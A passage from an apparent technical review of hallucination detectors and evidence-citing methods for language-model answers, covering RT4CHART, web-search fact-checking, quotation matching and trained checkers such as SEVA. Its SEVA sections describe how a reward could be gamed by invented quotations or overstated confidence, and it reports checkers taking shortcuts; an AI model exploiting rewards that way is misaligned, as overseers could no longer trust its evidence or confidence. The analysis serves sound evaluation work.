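| c4: "The drug was approved in 2024" | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found | none |

No chunk contains both the number of participants (240, in s1) and the fraction who received the drug (half, in s4), so only the second pass can recover c2. With the default window of 25 sentences and overlap of 10, the entire report would fit into one chunk and the first pass could find the answer, but in a long source two facts can still be too far apart to share a chunk.

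RT4CHART then combines the claim verdicts into a verdict on the answer. The answer is refuted if any claim is refuted, "not found" if no claim is refuted but at least one is not found, and passes only if every claim has support. The drug-trial summary therefore fails because of c3, and would still fail because of c4 if c3 were removed. Errors add up again under this strict rule. A checker that wrongly rejects 3% of sound claims would flag about 26% of answers made up of ten sound claims, if the errors are independent.

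Reading everything twice takes many model calls. If every step is a separate call, an answer with S sentences and n claims needs S calls to extract the claims, n × K to check each claim against each chunk, and n for the second pass. Checking the four claims above takes 12 + 4 = 16 calls, plus the extraction. With the default settings, ten claims from five sentences and a source of 55 sentences need 5 + 30 + 10 = 45 calls, whereas a single prompt for all the errors needs one. But Yu and colleagues paid only $27.93 to check 2,675 answers with GPT-4o mini, or about one cent per answer.

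### How well RT4CHART detects hallucinations

Yu and colleagues tested whether RT4CHART flags the answers that contain hallucinations, using RAGTruth++, which has 408 answers, and RAGTruth-Enhance, a set of 2,675 answers that they relabelled.

| Benchmark | Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RAGTruth++ | GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
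| RAGTruth++ | Vectara | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 |
| RAGTruth++ | LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | RT4CHART | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Vectara | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | LettuceDetect | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 |

RT4CHART's reported 83% improvement in F1 on RAGTruth++ is relative to Vectara, the best baseline in the main comparison, which scores 0.424. But in a later experiment, a single prompt to the same model that RT4CHART uses already reaches 0.727. Most of the advantage over Vectara therefore comes from using a language model as the judge. The claims, chunks and second pass together add about 0.05.

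The second pass raised F1 from 0.740 to 0.776 on RAGTruth++ but did not change it on RAGTruth-Enhance. On both benchmarks, recall rose and precision fell slightly, whereas c2 suggests that this step would reduce false alarms by recovering supported claims. The second pass must have exposed more errors that were not visible in the chunks, but also raised some new false alarms.

Chunk size mattered more. On RAGTruth-Enhance, windows of 25 or 35 sentences gave an F1 between 0.830 and 0.840, while windows of 15 gave 0.777 with a five-sentence overlap and 0.743 with a ten-sentence overlap. At 15 sentences, the larger overlap doubles the number of chunks, giving the judge more chances to refute a sound claim by mistake, which may explain the drop. At 25 sentences, the larger overlap did not lower F1.

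Yu and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o mini with a stronger model, GLM-4.7, and described performance as broadly stable. F1 rose to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but fell to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance, where precision dropped to 0.663. Both changes are larger than the gain from the second pass. Repeated runs with the same model varied much less (standard deviation 0.014).

Under any of these settings, RT4CHART can still miss a change in certainty, such as a dropped "may". It also flags too many sound answers when the source is repetitive or contradicts itself.

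### Finding the bad answer is easier than finding the bad words

On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART's F1 drops from 0.845 for whole answers to 0.475 for spans. The span score measures how well the words RT4CHART marks in the answer match the words that human annotators marked. Yu and colleagues scored the passages from the source separately, and only for contradictions.

A checker can correctly judge that a summary contains hallucinations but flag the wrong claims. If it had flagged only c1 in the drug-trial summary, its verdict on the whole summary would still have been correct, because c3 and c4 are hallucinated.

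Part of the gap comes from RT4CHART marking too much text. It often marks a whole sentence, but *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports that the median hallucinated span in the original RAGTruth is five tokens long. If a checker marks all 20 words of a sentence in which five are wrong, and the words are about equally long, precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.40, although a reader would still find the error quickly.

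RT4CHART caught 92% of the hallucinated answers but only 58.6% of the hallucinated text, so it must often have found one error in an answer and missed others. Coarse marking cannot explain the missed text. LettuceDetect, unlike RT4CHART, had higher precision than recall. Almost 73% of the text it marked was hallucinated, but it found only 29% of the hallucinated text, for an F1 of 41.9%.

The single prompt has the largest gap between answer and span scores. On RAGTruth++, its F1 was 0.727 for answers and 0.081 for spans, compared with 0.776 and 0.404 for RT4CHART. The best argument for RT4CHART's extra calls is that they make the marks far more useful to someone correcting the answer, although they improve the yes-or-no decision only a little. A person using RT4CHART should still read the whole of a flagged answer, including the unmarked sentences.

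### Searching the web when there is no source

The simplest search query is the claim itself. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) entered claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact unchanged into a search engine and kept the top ten results. It excluded fact-checking sites because they would have revealed the verdicts, and was left with no evidence for 667 claims.

Huo and colleagues searched with the user's question and the generated answer combined, to find passages that address the question and might support that answer. But a query containing the answer may favour pages that repeat it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's website for "Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership", received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed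 the claim, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. A search for the current CEO, without a name, would not have favoured pages about the previous one.

The automated fact-checker in *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) first has a language model list primary sources, such as official records or the account on which someone made a statement. It then asks Google's AI Mode for dated information about the claims, starting with those sources. AI Mode returns a chronological summary with links, which a second prompt uses to label each claim true, false or unverifiable. The labels combine as in RT4CHART, so one false claim makes the whole input false. The process takes about six seconds per claim, half of it for the search.

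Removing the list of primary sources did not significantly change accuracy, but Eldifrawi and colleagues keep it because it should steer the search away from blogs and forums. The evidence is an AI-written summary rather than a verbatim passage, which is a bigger weakness for an evidence-grounded diagnostic.

### When to stop searching

Unlike a search of a supplied document, a web search can go on indefinitely, so it needs a stopping rule. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), for example, the search stops when a model judges the information sufficient or after 15 attempts.

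Models tend to stop searching too early. According to *DoGBench* (2026), search agents tested on an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) therefore tests a separate small network that scores the evidence from 0 to 1. The search stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds.

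For a question that takes several steps to answer, *HALT* (2026) first lists the evidence each step requires. A checker then labels every retrieved sentence as a match, a partial match or no match for each item on the list, and the search stops only when every item has a full match. For c2, the list would contain the number of participants and the share who received the drug. If the search stopped at the first match, the checker could have the total of 240 participants but not the share needed to calculate the figure of 120.

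A checklist doesn't help if the evidence doesn't exist. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) has a separate stopping condition for when further searching is unlikely to help. A diagnostic should then return "not found" and show what it searched, because on the open web that verdict means only that a limited search found nothing.

### When the evidence is outdated

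Old evidence can support a claim that is no longer true, as in the PayPal case, or appear to refute a correct one. Huo and colleagues found an answer that gave a celebrity's age as 34 "as of 2021", while the retrieved passage, written several years earlier, gave it as 26.

Reading the full page seems to help. Walters and colleagues tested seven model configurations on facts that had changed after the models' training. Answers were outdated in 6.4% of cases when the model read only search snippets, and in 1.3% when it opened and cited a page. The models chose when to open a page, so other differences may contribute to the gap. In a more direct test, one model endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was in its prompt. A smaller model given the page still endorsed eight of 49, down from 16.

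How recent the evidence should be depends on the question. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) allows only pages from before the date of the claim, because a fact-checker at the time could not have seen later ones. That is the right rule for judging whether a politician's statement was accurate when it was made, but someone reading an AI answer usually wants to know whether it is true now. CAAFC calls for evidence from both the time of the claim and the present.

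Eldifrawi and colleagues also used CAAFC to look for outdated evidence in existing datasets. They selected claims for which the verdicts of three language models, based on the new evidence from Google, all differed from the dataset's label. They attribute the conflict to outdated or incomplete evidence for 57 of 500 claims in AVeriTeC, 73 of 733 in CoverBench and 245 of 5,000 in FACTors. Three people reviewed 100 of these cases and largely agreed that the new evidence was better.

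One of their main examples is unconvincing, however. The claim, which AVeriTeC labels true, is that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks don't protect the public from the coronavirus. All three models changed the verdict to false when given newer evidence that officials discouraged mask-wearing in early 2020 and later reversed the advice. But a later reversal doesn't refute a claim about what the Surgeon General had said before. Dated evidence helps only if the checker also works out which date the claim refers to.

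After Eldifrawi and colleagues removed the disputed claims, CAAFC's accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 78% to 88%, using the dataset's own evidence both times. Deleting 57 errors would by itself produce this rise, because CAAFC had judged 390 of the 500 claims correctly, and 390 of the remaining 443 is 88%. The gains on the other two datasets are consistent with the same explanation. Switching from the datasets' evidence to Google's on the remaining claims added only 0.5 to 1.9 points. Even that comparison is biased toward Google's evidence, because the removed claims were ones on which models using it had disagreed with the label.

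Web search is the wrong way to check some claims. One claim in CoverBench is that net interest expense rose by 1.0% between 2017 and 2018. The dataset supplies a cruise company's financial report, in which the expense rises from $267.8 million to $270.4 million, so the claim is correct. But the claim doesn't name the company. Google's summary covered US government interest payments and a University of Guelph report with a 0.9% change in revenue, and ended by stating that the figure couldn't be verified without knowing whose it was.

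## Making sure the quoted passage exists and is precise enough

A model generates quotations word by word, like the rest of its output, so it can change a word, merge two sentences or invent the passage. How often that happens depends on the model and the instructions. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked fourteen models 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to back every clinical claim with a verbatim quotation. Depending on the model, 66% to 100% of the quotations appeared in the cited section, allowing for ellipses and formatting differences.

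GPT-5.4 reached 97% in that test. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), the same model extracted parents' concerns from interview transcripts, and only 47% of its quotations were verbatim (59% ignoring punctuation). The instructions called for the parents' own words but did not require exact copying, which may explain much of the gap. The test also used only ten transcripts.

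Models are no more reliable when asked whether a passage contains certain words. Verma found that in about two-thirds of the cases where a model accepted a bad legal citation, it described the cited page as "expressly" stating or "directly" supporting the proposition. Some filings included what they presented as verbatim quotes from the cited authority. In 92% of the hard cases where GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation with such a quote, the quoted words were not on the page. A plain text search would have caught those errors, so ordinary software should do this check.

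### Citing sentences by number

The simplest safeguard is to have the model cite sentences by number instead of quoting them. A program numbers the sentences of the source, checks that each number the model returns exists, and copies out the matching sentence. For the drug-trial claim "No participant left the study early", the model would return "s3", and the reader would see that sentence exactly as it appears in the report. If the model returned "s7", the program would reject it because the report has only four sentences. VeriTrail, which traces a false claim back to the step that produced it, also uses sentence identifiers.

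Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with "Deterministic Quoting", the general pattern in which software copies the quotation and the model cannot alter it. Numbers are also much shorter than quotations, so generating them takes less compute.

A valid sentence number can still point to the wrong sentence. If the model returned "s2" for the claim above, the program would accept it and show the reader a sentence about pain scores. This method also returns whole sentences, even when the evidence is only a few words in a long one.

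### Matching a quotation to the source

To get evidence shorter than a sentence, the model has to copy the words and a program has to find them. Asking the model for character positions is unreliable, because models miscount. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, asks only for the quotation and locates it in three steps:

1. Search the source for the exact string.
2. If that fails, ignore differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and find the most similar stretch of text.
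3. Accept that stretch if its similarity to the quotation is at least 0.85. Otherwise, drop the claim.

The similarity measure counts the characters that a program would have to delete or insert to turn one string into the other:

similarity = 1 − (deletions + insertions) / (combined length of the two strings)

On a sample of 1,000 groups of news articles, 88% of Claude Opus 4.8's quotations matched exactly, another 9% matched approximately, and the program dropped the remaining 3%. With Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, the share that matched exactly or approximately fell from 97% to about 90%.

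Approximate matching can accept a misquotation that changes the meaning. Suppose the model quotes s3 as "Ten patients in the drug group left the study because of nausea", when the source says "Two". Turning "Two" into "Ten" takes two deletions and two insertions, and each sentence has 64 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/128, or about 0.97. A threshold high enough to reject this quote would also reject many harmless differences, which score lower. The program should instead show the source's own words and have the checker judge the claim against them. Guan's method can do both, because it stores the position of the matched text and later tests the finished sentence against that text.

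Even an exact match can point to the wrong passage if the same words appear more than once. That happened with 4% of the quotations in Guan's sample.

A tool that has to answer a reader's request would leave gaps if it dropped every claim without a match. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeats the prompt up to five times if approximate matching fails. If it still finds no match, it returns the passage that the generator cited for the whole sentence or, if there is none, all the source documents. The result may be thousands of words long, so a tool that does this should tell the reader that it couldn't find a shorter passage.

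### Genuine quotations that prove too little

A successful match shows only that the passage exists. Zhang and colleagues also had a model judge whether the quotations attached to each claim fully supported that claim. The percentages below are out of all the claims each model made.

| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Supported after a search for missing evidence |
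|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation covered the dose and the benefit but not the 12 weeks. Sentence length explains only some of the differences between models. Claude Opus 5 wrote more sentences of over 35 words than GPT-5.4, but it also did worse on sentences of similar length.

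For the last column, the judge searched the guideline sections that each model had read for the missing details. It usually found them, so most of these claims had a basis in the source but the quotation was too short. The same model judged the support and ran the search, so any leniency would raise this column too, but its verdicts agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81).

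Changing the prompt to require quotations for every point in a sentence improved support for most models, but a gap remained.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

Another approach is to choose the evidence first and write the answer from it. *SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) builds answers from marked verbatim spans joined by free text. For example, an answer might say that a song "was originally released by [1 Bing Crosby] in [1 1943]", where the first number in each bracket identifies the source. A program can check every span by comparing it with the source text, but it can't check the joining words this way. In the drug trial, "[half of the participants] [left the study because of nausea]" combines genuine spans from s4 and s3 into a false statement. The format also works poorly for summaries, because they need more rewording.

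Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, allow free rewording. Their method has three steps:

1. A model selects relevant spans from the source. A program locates them by string matching and discards any that it can't find.
2. The model arranges the spans in groups, one for each sentence it will write.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time, using the group for that sentence and the sentences it has already written.

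Each group then serves as the citation for its sentence. Slobodkin and colleagues compared this method with ALCE, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Human annotators judged the support:

| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Average cited text per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ALCE | 89.3% | 844 tokens |
| Summaries | Attribute First | 79.9% | 75 tokens |
| Answers to questions | ALCE | 87.6% | 2,153 tokens |
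| Answers to questions | Attribute First | 94.4% | 48 tokens |

The short citations were also better for answers, but for summaries they lowered support by nine percentage points. The annotators found 109 sentences unsupported. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the source sentence containing the selected span or in the next one. In the last step, the model receives the documents with the spans highlighted, so it can pick up details from the surrounding text.

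Guan's system, CAMS, looks for such additions after writing. It summarises several documents at once, in these steps:

1. Split each document into claims, and attach a located quotation to every claim.
2. Merge claims from different documents that state the same fact. Two claims must entail each other before they merge, because a simple measure of similarity would also merge "30 killed" with "47 killed".
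3. Give each merged claim an identifier, such as g3, linked to all its passages.
4. Select claims for the summary and write it, ending each sentence with the identifiers of the claims it uses.
5. Test whether the cited passages entail the whole sentence. Then split the sentence into single facts and test each one, to catch anything that goes beyond the evidence (overflow).
6. Repair a sentence that fails, at most twice, and then drop it.

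Suppose g3 points to s3 and the draft reads "Two patients left the study because of nausea, which proved severe [g3]". A test of the whole sentence might pass, since s3 supports most of it. The overflow test would check "the nausea was severe" separately and find no support for it.

Every sentence links to real source text because the program looks up its identifiers in a stored table, but that text may not support the sentence. In Guan's diagnostics, 10% of the extracted claims weren't supported by their own quotations, and filtering reduced that to 6%. By another measure, 12% of claims had errors in the names, times or places that the model had added to make the claims understandable on their own.

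Guan compared CAMS with Attribute First and with a model that cites passages as it writes. Annotators judged 255 claims from each system:

| Method | Claims fully supported | Cited text per claim | Relative cost | Time per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage citations | 68% | 95 tokens | 1 | 10 s |
| Attribute First | 82% | 34 tokens | 2.5 | 28 s |
| CAMS | 89% | 22 tokens | 8 | 75 s |

The shortest citations had the best support here, whereas the longer citations did in the earlier test of summaries. This is probably because ALCE cited entire documents in the summary test, and these contain the evidence for almost anything a faithful summary mentions. A 95-token passage can easily miss that evidence.

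Merging claims helped most with facts that appear in several documents. CAMS found 64% of the documents that supported such a fact, but only 31% without merging. Attribute First found 38%.

### Finding the evidence afterwards

A checker often receives an answer that another generator has already written, so it can't choose the evidence in advance. Guan tested the effect of this with a version of CAMS in which the model wrote without identifiers and an entailment model assigned the citations afterwards. Citation precision, which is roughly the share of citations that support their sentence, dropped only from 84% to 79%. But 11% of the sentences got no citation at all, and the average number of passages per claim fell from 1.8 to 1.3, because the search tended to find a single best match.

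The main benefit of recording the evidence during writing was therefore complete coverage. The small loss of precision is encouraging for checkers, but this version searched claims that CAMS had already extracted and merged, and searching the raw documents could do worse.

LAQuer searches the raw documents for support for a phrase that the reader selects in the answer, such as "They deserve to know what they are eating". It uses one prompt to rewrite the phrase so that it makes sense by itself, replacing "They" with "Consumers", and a second to find the source spans that support it. If the generator has already cited a passage for the sentence, LAQuer searches only that passage.

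Hirsch and colleagues tested the method on simulated selections. The lengths below leave out common words such as "the", and the support figures come from a small human evaluation, with 20 examples per condition:

| Task | Evidence shown | Length | Selections fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | All source documents | 1,682 words | 91.5% |
| Summaries | Spans found by LAQuer | 32 words | 39.0% |
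| Answers to questions | All source documents | 4,637 words | 90.9% |
| Answers to questions | Spans found by LAQuer | 38 words | 59.5% |

The spans often left out the broader topic. In one example, they covered the "issues" in a confirmation hearing but not that the hearing was for the Supreme Court. An automatic entailment metric gave higher scores, 49.7% for summaries and 65.4% for answers. Hirsch and colleagues also tried to find the evidence by comparing the model's internal representations of the answer and the source. This worked for at most 18% of selections, by the automatic metric, when the search covered all the documents.

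Starting from the spans chosen by Attribute First made the prompts about ten times shorter and cut the evidence to 15–17 words. But generating the text with Attribute First needs prompts 90% longer than usual, which is easier to justify if readers will check many phrases.

A trained classifier avoids both misquotation and long prompts. *Fast Evidence Extraction for Grounded Language Model Outputs* (Mani, Liang and Lipton, 2024) describes one built at Abridge, a company that turns doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. For each line of a note, the classifier scores every sentence in the transcript and returns the highest-scoring ones.

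The study compared three versions. EarlyFusion processes each note line together with each transcript sentence, so it has to reprocess the transcript for every line. LateFusion encodes the transcript once and reuses the result, which is faster but compares the two texts less closely. MidFusion also reuses the encoding, then adds a layer that compares individual words. Human annotators found the evidence satisfactory in 96% of 250 examples for EarlyFusion, 94% for MidFusion and 90% for LateFusion.

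Those models had about 400,000 training examples. On a public benchmark with only a few thousand, F1 was 78.8 for EarlyFusion, 74.5 for MidFusion and 53.1 for LateFusion, even after extra training on question-answering data. Mani and colleagues report that MidFusion is 5.8 times faster, so it seems the best compromise when training data is scarce.

The 94% for MidFusion isn't comparable with LAQuer's 39% because the annotators at Abridge asked whether the evidence was concise and covered the line, while LAQuer's evaluators required full support for a rewritten claim, including its context. The clinical task also includes lines that no selected passage can fully check. For example, a note may contain the default line "No clubbing or cyanosis" although nobody mentioned either condition, and only the entire transcript is complete evidence that neither was mentioned.

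### How long should a passage be?

Citing exact spans gives a reader much less text to read. Using human annotations of news summaries, Hirsch and colleagues calculated that the evidence for one fact averages 128 characters, compared with 279 for the full sentences that contain it and 4,680 for the documents.

However, very short units may make it harder for a model to cite well. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided sources into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered 585 queries about long documents and cited the chunks by number. To separate the effect of chunk size from that of the amount of evidence, Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text in total.

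The F1 score here combines precision, the share of cited chunks with relevant information, and recall, which measures whether the chunks together support the statement. F1 was highest with chunks of four to eight sentences in 12 of 16 comparisons, and never highest with single sentences. For statements where Llama-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences, F1 rose from 0.372 with single sentences to 0.667 with chunks of eight. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

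Part of that improvement comes from the scoring. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences that together fully support the statement, but only three of them are relevant. Precision is 3/8 and F1 is 0.55 if the sentences are cited separately, but both scores are 1 if they are cited as one chunk, even though the reader sees the same text.

Wang and colleagues reply that recall cannot benefit in this way, and that it fell at the longest chunk size in 14 of 16 comparisons. This is good evidence against very long chunks but weaker evidence against single sentences. More direct evidence against single sentences is that models citing them in the 8-to-15 range gave about nine per statement, of which only 30–39% were relevant. A reader would have to look through about nine scattered sentences to find the three or so relevant ones.

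The best chunk size also depends on the task. For statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, Llama-70B did best with chunks of four sentences on questions that combine separate facts, and with chunks of 16 on summaries of government reports. When the researchers annotated a sample, they often had to read beyond the citation if chunks had one or two sentences. With chunks of 16 or more, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

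A tool can show readers more text than the checker judges by storing the exact span, highlighting it, and displaying the surrounding sentences in plain text. This would suit the Attribute First summaries, where the missing detail was often next to the selected span. The checker should still base its verdict on a stated set of spans, so that the surrounding text doesn't hide missing evidence.

### What a commercial interface guarantees

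Some providers now build passage citations into their model APIs. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation for Claude describes a version of citing by number. The system splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones. Claude outputs each citation in a standard internal format, which the system converts into the quoted text and its location. Developers don't pay for the quoted text as output.

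Claude's citations locate a passage by character range in plain text but only by page range in a PDF. Developers can control the length of the passages by supplying the source in ready-made blocks, which the system doesn't split further. Claude can't cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text.

In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". By November, Anthropic had removed that sentence but still described the same extraction process. Anthropic also states in a tutorial that citations cannot point to documents or locations the developer did not provide.

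Citations can be missing. If a developer asks Claude to extract fields from a document, Anthropic does not guarantee that each field will have a value or a citation. Claude may produce few citations or none if the prompt asks for only JSON. Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field and checking each line for a citation. A diagnostic built on this feature should mark a claim without a citation as "not checked" rather than "not found".

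A pointer can also be valid even when the cited passage doesn't support the claim. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude answers that the grass is green and cites "The grass is green." If it had answered that the grass was blue and cited the same sentence, the pointer would still be valid. To catch that error, a developer has to pass the claim and the cited text to a checker.

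## Training models to give evidence along with the verdict

Developers can also train a checker to return evidence with every verdict, but it will only learn to do this well if the training rewards good evidence. If the training compares only the checker's label with the gold label, then for the drug-trial claim "120 adults received the drug", a checker that worked out the number from s1 and s4 gets the same credit as one that guessed "supported" because the source mentions adults and a drug.

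*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shortcut, in which a model answers "supported" after checking only one part of a claim. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that rewarding results alone made small reasoning models less faithful to the source in the reasoning behind their correct answers.

A label-only checker may still learn to use the right evidence. For some of MiniCheck's training examples, GPT-4 wrote documents in which a fact followed only from two sentences combined, then rewrote each document without one of those sentences. To label both versions correctly, a model has to detect the missing sentence. But MiniCheck outputs only a score for the whole claim. It can't trace an error to particular words in the claim or the document, which the paper lists as a limitation.

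### SEVA's output

In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter checker to return more than a label. One of their examples pairs the claim "60% of participants significantly improved" with the source text "60% of subjects showed improvement".

| Part of the output | Content |
|---|---|
| Aligned spans | "60% of participants" matches "60% of subjects"; "significantly improved" is not found |
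| Reasoning steps | The percentage is supported; the qualifier is not |
| Label and confidence | Not attributable, 0.85 |
| Error type | Scope inflation |
| Suggested fix | Remove "significantly" |

The other five error types are a wrong number, an added or removed negation, a changed time, a swapped name and a fabrication. The label doesn't distinguish refuted claims from those not found, but each pair of spans is marked as match, mismatch or not found.

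GPT-4o-mini wrote outputs in this format for 4,992 claims from ANLI, a dataset of entailment examples, and the 3B model learned to imitate them. After this stage, only 72% of its responses had a valid format.

### Why an all-or-nothing reward stalled

The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each claim, and a program gives each response a reward r. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push for response i is its advantage:

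advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Yuan and colleagues first tried a reward of 1 for a readable response with the correct label and 0 for anything else. After 350 training steps, F1 was still below 65, about the same as before, and the share of valid responses had not improved. They attribute this to five to seven of the eight responses typically scoring zero, which leaves almost no difference in reward to learn from.

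The formula doesn't support this explanation. If two of eight responses earn a reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are about +1.7 and −0.6, far from the ±0.04 that Yuan and colleagues report. The advantages are zero only when all eight rewards are equal. At the reported success rate of 37%, that would happen in about 2.5% of groups if every response had the same chance of success. It would happen more often with a mix of very easy and very hard claims, but the cause of the stall remains unclear.

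A better argument against the all-or-nothing reward is that it gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-argued verdict. It also gives zero to both a careful analysis with the wrong label and unreadable text.

### A reward for each part

The replacement scores the parts separately:

R = 0.10 × format + 0.30 × spans + 0.30 × steps + 0.15 × label + 0.15 × diagnosis + confidence term

The first five scores range from 0 to 1. The confidence term is +0.15γ if the label is right and −0.10γ if it is wrong, where γ is the model's stated confidence.

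Take c3 from the drug trial, "No participant left the study early", which should be "not attributable". A response with full marks for every part and a confidence of 0.85 earns

0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.1275 ≈ 1.13

A response with equally good spans and steps but the wrong label, "attributable", loses the points for the label and the diagnosis and earns 0.70 − 0.085 ≈ 0.62. Unreadable text earns 0. An all-or-nothing reward would give 1 to the correctly labelled response and 0 to both of these.

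With the new reward, F1 rose from 64.9 to 69.0 and the share of valid responses rose to 100%. The reward doesn't encourage the model to state a confidence that matches how often it is right, although Yuan and colleagues describe the stated confidence as calibrated. If the model states a confidence of γ and its chance of being right is p, the expected confidence term is γ × (0.25p − 0.10), which grows with γ whenever p is above 0.4. A model that is only 50% sure therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 1.

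### What the alignment score of 0.997 measures

Yuan and colleagues report that the quality of the aligned spans rose from 0.917 to 0.997. According to the paper's appendix, each pair of spans earns:

- 0.3 if the claim span is not empty
- 0.3 if the source span is not empty or says "NOT_FOUND"
- 0.2 if the status is one of the three allowed values
- 0.1 for each span whose length is within set limits

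None of these rules compares the quotation with the source. For c3, a response that quoted the invented sentence "Ten patients withdrew because of headaches" would score 1.0, the same as one that quoted s3. The score of 0.997 therefore means that the model almost always fills in the fields properly, but its quotations could still be invented or irrelevant.

The other scores have the same weakness. A reasoning step gets full marks if it has an allowed judgment, names a part of the claim, and includes an explanation and evidence of sufficient length. When a claim is unsupported, any of the six error types gets the same credit, and so does any suggested fix that is long enough. The reward uses annotations only to check the verdict on whether the claim is attributable.

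Neither the results nor the error analysis includes a human check of the spans. Most of the printed examples look sensible, but one that the paper presents as an improvement includes the incorrect explanation that "30% and one-third are equivalent".

Adding a plain text comparison to the reward would at least stop the model from profiting from invented quotations.

### SEVA's accuracy and its retraining rounds

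The main accuracy test used ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims from 14 earlier datasets. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) built it by correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous claims. They also trained ClearCheck, an 8B checker that can give a label directly or write out its reasoning first.

| Checker | Output | Macro-F1 on ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|
| SEVA-3B before reinforcement learning | structured | 64.9 |
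| SEVA-3B | structured | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted for SEVA's format | structured | 69.8 |
| MiniCheck-7B | label only | 81.2 |
| ClearCheck-8B | label, with or without reasoning | 83.8 |

Reinforcement learning made SEVA stricter. SEVA wrongly accepted 25.4% of unsupported claims, down from 38.5%, but wrongly rejected 35.9% of supported ones, up from 31.8%. For example, it rejected a claim about reducing "emissions" because the source text read "greenhouse gas output".

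Yuan and colleagues blame the diagnosis score, and the formula supports their explanation. Rejecting a supported claim still earns 0.3 for the diagnosis, while accepting an unsupported one earns nothing. After weighting, the difference is 0.045, which creates a small incentive to reject when in doubt.

They also used the error types to retrain a 7B version. Each round measured which types the model handled worst, and a program generated new false claims with extra examples of those types. The first round only added rules to the prompt and changed little. The next three trained the model on the new claims:

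| Version | ClearFacts | FEVER | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 65.2 | 90.7 | 68.8 | 57.1 | 70.5 |
| Round 2 | 66.5 | 92.3 | 58.6 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| Round 3 | 65.2 | 91.9 | 55.0 | 71.4 | 70.9 |
| Round 4 | 65.1 | 92.2 | 56.4 | 72.0 | 71.4 |

By the last round, F1 rose by 14.9 points on HaluEval, which contains hallucinations written by a language model, but fell by 12.4 points on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Neither change was visible in the average. In one case, the model at first correctly rejected a claim that carrots "significantly" improve night vision in healthy adults, but accepted it after round 3.

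Yuan and colleagues suggest that the new claims taught the model to look more for changed names and numbers and less for changed qualifiers such as "significantly". That is plausible, but they did not compare their targeted claims with randomly chosen ones. The targeted claims also brought no lasting gain on ClearFacts, although they were aimed at weaknesses of the kind found there. Anyone who retrains a checker on its own mistakes should test it on several benchmarks after each round.

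### HalluGuard: a justification in free text

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained HalluGuard, a 4B model, to label a claim as grounded or hallucinated and to justify the label from the document. They started with about 86,000 web documents, rewritten in various styles, and had a model generate one true or false claim for each. A 32B model and a 0.6B model then labelled and justified every claim, giving a pair of responses for each. The researchers removed pairs in which the 32B model chose the wrong label or in which two other models didn't both prefer its response. They used the remaining 75,000 or so pairs to train HalluGuard to prefer the 32B model's responses.

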